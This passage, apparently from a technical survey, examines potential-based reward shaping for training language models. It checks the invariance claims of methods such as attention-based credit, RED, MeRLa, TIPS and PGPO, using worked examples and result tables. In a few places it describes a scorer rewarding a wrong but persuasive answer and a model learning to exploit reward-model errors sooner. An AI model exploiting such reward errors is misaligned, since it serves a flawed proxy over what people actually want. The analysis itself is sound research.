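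If a program scores the finished answer like any other prefix, Φ(end) stays in the return. Φ(prompt) is the same for every answer, so training maximises R + Φ(end). Any mistake the scorer makes about finished answers becomes part of the training objective.

Suppose the scorer gives the three finished answers 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, because the third is wrong but persuasive:

| Answer | Task reward | Final score | Total | Advantage |
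|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.07 |
| Second | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −1.34 |
| Third | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

GRPO now makes the third answer more likely, even though that answer is wrong. If the terminal potential had been zero, the same scorer error would not have affected the goal.

### Spreading a reward model's score over the tokens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores only complete answers, so Chan and colleagues looked for a way to divide each score among the answer's tokens without training anything new.

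Attention Based Credit uses the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's calculation. It takes the weights from the last layer and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer. If the finished answer scores r and token t has weight w_t, that token receives a reward of w_t r. The designer can mix these token rewards with the ordinary reward at the end.

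The paper's proof of policy invariance uses the potential

Φ(s) = r × (sum of the weights of the tokens so far)

This isn't a function of the prefix, because both r and the weights depend on how the answer ends. It also isn't zero at the end, where it equals r. The conclusion still holds for whole answers because the token rewards always add up to r. Each answer's total is therefore the original score or a fixed multiple of it, so the best policy is the same.

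Dividing the reward model's score among tokens according to its attention can make an algorithm that uses reward-to-go prefer the worse continuation partway through an answer. Suppose one continuation leads to a score of 10, with 80% of the attention on the tokens already written, and another leads to a score of 6, with 20% on those tokens. If the whole score is divided this way, the first has a reward-to-go of 2 and the second 4.8, so the algorithm prefers the second. Ordinarily it can ignore earlier rewards because later tokens can't change them, but here they can. Mixing in the ordinary final reward reduces the error. In an equal mixture, the values are 6 and 5.4, so the algorithm prefers the better continuation.

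Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model to answer requests. They also tested a version that spread the score evenly over all tokens.

| Task | Score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

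These are average rewards during training, so they measure learning speed as well as final quality. On film reviews, attention-based credit matched the best level of ordinary training in fewer than half the steps. The difference on summaries is within the margin of error. In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly achieved most of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from frequent rewards rather than the attention weights. *SCAR* (2025) calls those weights "a heuristic proxy for importance" and instead uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the score among parts of the text according to how much each adds.

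*RED* (2024) redistributes reward in a way that fits the theorem exactly. Each token receives the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. The last token receives the final score minus the score of the previous prefix, which equals the ordinary final reward plus a shaping term with a terminal potential of zero. The rewards sum to the score of the whole answer minus the score of the prompt alone.

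All these methods aim to preserve the best policy for the reward model, which is only an estimate of what people want. If the reward model scores long, confident answers above correct ones, even perfectly invariant shaping preserves that error. With faster training, the language model may even learn to exploit this error sooner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and saw no more over-optimisation than with ordinary training, but they did not explore the question fully.

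### MeRLa and a theorem that proves too much

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposes to add a second learned score to the reward model's. In this method, MeRLa, a small network reads numerical summaries of the prompt and the finished answer from a frozen language model and outputs one number, Φ(x,y). Before the main training, the network learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers in 64 auxiliary tasks. It then stays fixed, and the language model trains on

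R(x,y) + 0.3 Φ(x,y)

Chu claims that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the score can be written as a sum of potential differences over the tokens. With γ = 1, that sum is φ(x,y) − φ(x), where φ(x,y) is the potential of the finished answer and φ(x) is that of the prompt. In the proof sketch, Chu concludes that the extra term does not depend on the policy because only the initial and terminal states remain. But the terminal state is the answer, which the policy chooses, so the term does depend on the policy. For example, if two answers have rewards of 2.0 and 1.9, and the term adds 0 to the first and 0.3 to the second, the totals are 2.0 and 2.2, and the second answer now ranks higher.

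MeRLa also trains the network to stay close to the potential-based form, and Chu reports a remaining error of only 0.0034. This doesn't support the claim, because any score for complete answers can be written in that form by setting the finished answer's potential to its score and every shorter prefix's potential to zero. Requiring the potential to be zero at the end would exclude harmful scores, but MeRLa doesn't impose this requirement.

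The results support the same conclusion. With GRPO, MeRLa raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following judged by another model, from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%. A valid potential would have added the same number to every answer in a group, and GRPO would have removed it, so the gains, if they are real, come from a changed goal. The second score may well be a useful improvement to the reward model, but then it needs the same scrutiny as any other reward model. The evidence comes from three runs with a single base model. Chu also argues that the method can't reduce performance on average because it preserves the optimal policy, but that wouldn't follow even if the method did preserve it.

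### Rewarding searches that help

In *TIPS*, the agent answers factual questions with the help of a search engine. After each turn, which consists of some reasoning, a query and its results, a frozen copy of the agent estimates how likely it would be to give a correct answer. The potential is the logarithm of that probability, and the shaping reward for turn k is

α[Φ(S_k) − Φ(S_(k−1))]

where S_k is the text up to the end of that turn and α is a scale. If a search raises the probability from 1% to 20%, the potential rises from −4.6 to −1.6 and the reward is 3.0α.

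Xie and colleagues set the final potential to zero in their derivation, so the shaped reward-to-go differs from the original only by −αΦ(S_(k−1)). Their claim of invariance is therefore correct if the code also sets the final potential to zero. The general formula for the turn reward makes no exception for the last turn, so a programmer could easily leave the final potential in. The agent would then earn reward for finding evidence that raises its frozen copy's score, whatever answer the agent gives.

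In *TIPS*, Xie and colleagues sometimes replace the frozen copy with a newer one, which changes the potential. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on the predicted length of an answer, warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when the potential changes along with the policy. The guarantee still holds in *TIPS* because the potential never changes during an attempt, but Xie and colleagues report small shifts in returns while the critic adjusts to each replacement.

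They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and measured the share of exactly correct answers over seven sets of questions:

| Model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with *TIPS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 28.5% | 41.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | 30.2% | 30.9% | 33.6% |

The larger model gained most on questions that require several pieces of information, such as those in MuSiQue, where its score rose from 8.9% to 17.1%. PPO here used full returns without bootstrapping, so a correctly implemented potential could help only by giving the critic a better baseline. That fits the report that training was more stable with the potential, whereas ordinary PPO got worse late in training and GRPO collapsed.

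Limiting each change in potential as a safeguard can alter their sum. In an example from *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026), which describes a related method, three searches change the potential by 4, −3 and 0, so the first search should get a return of 1. Limiting each change to between −2 and 2 makes the return 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so a helpful search gets no credit. The paper's method instead adds a correction of at most 0.2 to the advantages of search actions, while the tokens of the final answer get credit only from the outcome.

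*IG-Search* (2026) also rewards searches for the information they add, by adjusting the advantages of the query's tokens. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it answered 43.0% of questions exactly, 0.9 points more than the best step-level alternative. The paper lists as a benefit that the agent keeps learning when every sampled answer is wrong. In that case, the information score determines the direction of learning instead of the task reward, so the quality of learning depends on how good that score is.

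### Differences used directly as advantages

Some methods use the change in potential, Φ(s') − Φ(s), as the advantage of a step instead of using the shaped return. This correctly estimates how good the step was if Φ equals the expected reward under the current policy. Otherwise, the error in Φ remains in the estimate, because the calculation leaves out the later steps that would cancel it. The survey *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) cites evidence that shaping with the value function of a different policy can be harmful.

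*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the potential from the agent's own attempts. It samples several attempts at a task, groups the steps at which the agent saw the same text, and averages the discounted final rewards that followed. A step in a failed attempt can therefore earn credit if it led to a situation from which other attempts succeeded. The method normalises the change in potential among steps from the same situation and adds it to an existing step-level advantage, with a weight that falls as the agent succeeds more often.

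Zheng and colleagues explicitly don't claim policy invariance. Their definition of a situation also brings back the problem of two routes, because it includes only the current observation. In one of their examples, the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The message "You arrive at cabinet 1" could appear whether or not the agent is carrying a hot mug, and both cases would have the same potential.

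With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PGPO succeeded on 93.0% of familiar household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 90.2% for GiGPO, the method it extends. On unfamiliar tasks it reached 88.7%, behind another recent method, HGPO, at 90.2%. The gain depended on the weighting, since keeping the potential term at full weight throughout lowered success on familiar tasks from 89.7% to 87.6%.

*TACO* (2026) uses a difference of potentials to train models to use tools. It proves the standard invariance theorem but calls it "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because GRPO's normalisation departs from the formula and the potential only approximates the true value.

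For mathematics problems, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, interrupt the model after each reasoning step and make it give a provisional answer. They measure its confidence C and the average probability A that it gives to the tokens of the correct answer. The potential is

Φ = 1.5AC + 0.5A − C

The potential is 1 when the model is confident and right, −1 when it is confident and wrong, and 0 when it has no confidence and gives the correct answer zero probability. The program rescales each change in potential to between 0 and 1, takes its exponential and subtracts the batch average, so the changes no longer cancel. For example, if the largest rise and the largest fall are equal in size, they rescale to 1 and 0, and no change rescales to 0.5. Before the averages are subtracted, that rise and fall together contribute e + 1, or 3.72, while two steps with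 no change contribute 3.30.

The method also reduces the credit for steps after the model has found the solution, which is meant to stop it from checking its work endlessly. Wu and colleagues report answers about 25% shorter for a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics tests, with accuracy up by 6.7% and 3.3%. Without discounting, a reward for correctness alone is the same for a short correct answer as for a long one. The designers therefore deliberately added a preference for stopping early to the goal.
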